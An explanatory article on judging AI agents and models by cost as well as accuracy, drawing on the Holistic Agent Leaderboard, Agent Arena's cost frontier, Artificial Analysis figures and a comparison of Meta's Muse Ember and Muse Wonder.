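The same Princeton group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al., published in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026). They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, an agent with GPT-5 cost $171 and was about two points more accurate than another agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which cost $1,577.

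In the study's best-known result, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Three of the four models were Claude models, with reasoning either off or at a "high" setting of 4,096 tokens, which is a small budget for a long task. The fourth was OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort, and OpenAI does not disclose those token budgets. The result shows that extra reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning usually reduces it. On a set of competitive programming problems, Princeton University's *HAL* lists o4-mini at 53.1% accuracy with low effort and 64.8% with high effort, at about three times the cost.

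A small correction can also change which systems are worth considering. In the October 2025 figures from the first section, Kapoor and colleagues put o4-mini three points behind GPT-5 on scientific data analysis. The conference version gives both models 30%, which leaves no reason to pay about five times as much for GPT-5.

The leaderboard now covers 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models and is working on measures of reliability instead. Its top agents all use models from 2025, so it is no longer useful for deciding what to buy.

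### The marginal price of a point

Agent Arena, from the company behind Chatbot Arena, compares models on tasks that its users give to agents. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed 49 models, with data from about 1.8 million sessions. Its score, "net improvement", combines signals such as task completion and tool reliability. Nine models were on the frontier:

| Model | Median cost per task | Net improvement | Extra cost per extra point |
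|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | $0.04 | 4.28 | |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | $0.21 | 6.74 | $0.07 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | $0.38 | 7.61 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.69 | 7.66 | $6.20 |
| GPT 5.5 (High) | $0.74 | 7.73 | $0.71 |
| GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | $0.97 | 8.90 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | $1.11 | 9.78 | $0.16 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | $1.38 | 10.86 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | $1.78 | 12.19 | $0.30 |

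The last column gives the marginal price of a point, which is the rise in cost from the row above divided by the rise in score. Raising the cost from $0.74 to $0.97 adds 1.17 points at $0.20 each, and raising it from $1.38 to $1.78 adds 1.33 points at $0.30 each. Someone who values a point at $0.25 per task should therefore not pay for the last step.

The price of each extra point does not rise steadily, however. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $0.31 more than Qwen3.8 Max and scores only 0.05 points higher, which works out to $6.20 per extra point. A buyer who needs a higher score than Qwen's could skip the next two rows and consider GPT 5.5 (xHigh), which costs about $0.46 for each point above Qwen. The 0.05-point gap may also be noise, which would make the $6.20 figure nearly meaningless. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in the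 top ten of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, differed by less than the errors in its tests, so a buyer who pays more to move up one place on such a list may not get a better agent.

Claude Opus 5 (Max), which cost $3.31 per task and scored 11.95, is off the frontier because Opus 5 (High) scored slightly higher at little more than half the cost. But this holds only for the overall ranking. When Arena split the tasks by type, Opus 5 (Max) came first for general chat, which includes creative writing and everyday research. A buyer with one kind of work should check the chart for that work before ruling out a system.

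The same data show how much extra reasoning effort bought. "Standard" here means the version without an effort label.

| Change in effort | Extra cost per task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, standard to High | $0.31 | +1.38 |
| GPT 5.5, High to xHigh | $0.23 | +1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, standard to High | $0.46 | +0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5, High to Max | $1.53 | −0.24 |

More reasoning effort was well worthwhile for GPT 5.5, less so for Opus 4.7 and apparently not at all for Opus 5. The benefit depends on the model and the setting it starts from, so it isn't safe to assume that more reasoning generally helps or hurts.

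### Why some charts draw straight lines between systems

Some charts, including ones in both Princeton papers, join the systems on the frontier with straight lines and drop any system below a line. They do this because dividing tasks between two systems at random, as with checkers A and B earlier, gives an average cost and score somewhere on the line between them.

Suppose a buyer sends 74% of tasks to Qwen3.8 Max and 26% to Claude Opus 5 (High). The average cost is about $0.74 and the average score about 8.8. GPT 5.5 (High) costs the same but scores 7.73, so it falls below the line joining those two models. If the frontier allowed such mixtures, only Luna, GLM, Qwen and Opus 5 would stay on it, though GPT 5.6 Sol would miss it by 0.02 points. This calculation is only an illustration, because Arena publishes median costs, and the median cost of a mixture is not the average of the two medians.

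The lines assume that the buyer cares only about averages over many tasks. Someone with a single important task can't send 26% of it to Opus 5. They also assume that running two systems costs no more than running one, which may be false for a small company that has to set up and test both.

Kapoor and colleagues also draw a line from the point of zero cost and zero accuracy, since a buyer can always leave tasks undone. Suppose one agent costs $1 per task and solves 10% of tasks, while another costs $2 per task and solves 50%. The first agent drops out of the comparison because giving half of the tasks to the second and skipping the rest would solve 25% for the same average of $1 per task. This is reasonable if skipping a task does no more harm than failing it.

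Random division is also the crudest way to combine two systems. The escalation strategy can do better than any point on the line because it uses the expensive model only after the cheap one has failed. But it needs a way to recognise failure, and many tasks don't come with tests.

### How failing early looks cheap

Cost per task usually means total spending divided by the number of tasks, whether or not the system solved them. A system that gives up quickly will then look cheap. Suppose three systems attempt the same 100 tasks:

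| | System J | System K | System L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Cost of each solved task | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Cost of each failed task | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.01 |
| Total cost | $26.00 | $59.00 | $1.40 |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.59 | $0.01 |
| Cost per success | $1.30 | $0.84 | $0.14 |
| Cost per task if a person finishes each failure for $5 | $4.26 | $2.09 | $4.51 |

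System J costs less than half as much per task as system K, but only because it abandons most of its tasks early. The two spend the same on a task they solve. When total cost, including failed attempts, is divided by the number of tasks solved, J is more expensive than K.

But L has the lowest cost per success while solving only the ten easiest tasks. Cost per success can also be the same with and without retries. In the example at the start of this section, an agent with one attempt costs $1 / 0.6, or $1.67, per success, and so does an agent with up to five attempts, although the first solves 60% of tasks and the second 99%, so cost per success can't replace accuracy. The last row is the most useful for a buyer who needs every task done, and it puts K far ahead. It requires an estimate of what a failure costs, and the total would be higher if someone also had to check which tasks had failed.

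Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines cost per task in the usual way, as the price of all the tokens a model uses divided by the number of tasks, including those it fails. It gives each benchmark the same weight as in the firm's index.

Arena poses a different problem because its users choose the tasks and decide when to stop. A model reprocesses the earlier conversation at each turn, so later tasks in a long session cost more. People stay longer with models they like, which would make good models look expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session. This makes the comparison fairer, but someone who works in long sessions will pay more than the chart shows. The median also hides expensive tasks. If 90 tasks cost $1 each and 10 cost $50 each, the median is $1, but the average, which determines the bill, is $5.90. Readers concerned about expensive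 tasks can view the 95th percentile on Arena.

### Prices, cached tokens and computation

Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and for agents this discount can matter more than the list price. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens and resending the whole history. The model receives 2.55 million input tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. Meta's small model Muse Ember launched at $0.10 per million new input tokens and $0.004 per million cached ones. At those prices, the input costs about $0.02 with caching and $0.26 without it. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the cache works. Artificial Analysis uses each model's typical cache rate from live measurements instead of the rate during the test.

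Token prices alone are a poor guide to the bill, and so are token counts. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), four models effectively tied at 51 points on the firm's Intelligence Index:

| Model | Output tokens for the whole index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 94 million | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 109 million | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 125 million | $0.21 |
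| GLM-5.2 (max) | 141 million | $0.37 |

Luna wrote more than GPT-5.4 but cost less than a quarter as much. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers compared accuracy with tokens used, but for only one when they compared it with dollar cost.

The right measure depends on the question. Kapoor and colleagues argue that buyers need costs in dollars, because that is what they pay. They object to stand-ins such as the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which developers can choose to make their own models look good. A researcher comparing the efficiency of two designs needs a measure that doesn't change with a provider's prices. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell 80% after its release, but readers can't tell from the price whether the model did less computation. Publishing token counts as well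 as dollars lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices. Token counts measure computation only roughly, however, since a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

Some prices don't reflect computation at all. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists two models at $0.00, although running them uses hardware and electricity. Other prices are estimates. *Mint-Agent* (2026) introduces two finance models that its developers run themselves, and estimates their cost from the prices of the public models they were built from. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated $0.21 per task, compared with $0.96 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A moderate error in the estimate wouldn't close that gap, but a bank that ran the model on its own servers would also pay for the hours they sat idle.

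Costs on a benchmark can also differ from costs in practice because customers use the system differently. NovelQA gives models a novel and asks all the questions about it at once. Kapoor and colleagues found that, under this setup, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. If readers ask their questions one at a time, the second system has to reprocess the book for each question, and looking up passages costs less than a twentieth as much. Caching would narrow that gap today.

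Reports usually omit one-time costs too. The same researchers searched for shorter prompts that kept an agent's accuracy on a question-answering test. These prompts cut the agent's running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, but the search also cost money, so they saved money overall only after about 1,350 tasks.

### Muse Ember and Muse Wonder

Two Meta models differ modestly in score but greatly in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember scores 36 points on the Intelligence Index at $0.14 per task, while Muse Wonder scores 44 at $6.95. Wonder costs about 50 times as much for eight more points, or $0.85 per task for each extra point. Ember also matched the score of Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same list prices for new input and output but cost $0.41 per task. Ember's cached input was 60% cheaper, and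 it wrote about a third as many output tokens.

Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) advertised Ember as offering more "intelligence per dollar" than its small rivals. This ratio favours cheap models almost regardless of quality. By this measure, Ember is about 40 times better than Wonder, and a model that scored 5 points for a cent would be about twice as good as Ember.

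The comparison was out of date within a month. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a new version at $0.08 per task. Meta had cut input and output prices by 30% and the cached price by half, which outweighed a rise in output from 84,000 to 96,000 tokens per task. Wonder's lead shrank to three points, and the marginal price of a point rose from $0.85 to $2.29, although Wonder itself had not changed.

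Suppose the original eight points meant that Wonder solved eight more tasks in every hundred. Wonder costs $681 more per hundred tasks, or about $85 for each extra success. By Zellinger and Thomson's reasoning, Wonder is worth the money if a failure costs the buyer more than that.

But a buyer can't tell from the index whether eight points mean eight more solved tasks. It averages nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and some of its components are not success rates. On a test of office automation, Ember scored 68.1%, level with Wonder, so a company with that kind of work might gain nothing from the more expensive model. As a coding agent in Meta's own software, Ember 1.1 scored 46 at $0.08 per task, and Wonder scored 44 at $7.59. Factual knowledge is Ember's main weakness. On the Omniscience benchmark, the original version answered only 21.1% of questions correctly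 and declined to answer 64%.

A point also changes meaning when Artificial Analysis revises its index. In September, the firm gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 61 at its second-highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the current version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives the model 37 at its highest setting. A budget rule such as "pay up to $1 per point" would no longer work after the revision.

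Buyers can get a better answer by running both models on their own tasks, but this is expensive when the gap is small. If each model solves about half of the tasks, reliably detecting an eight-point difference takes around 600 separate tasks for each model. At the index's November costs, those runs would cost about $84 for Ember and $4,170 for Wonder.
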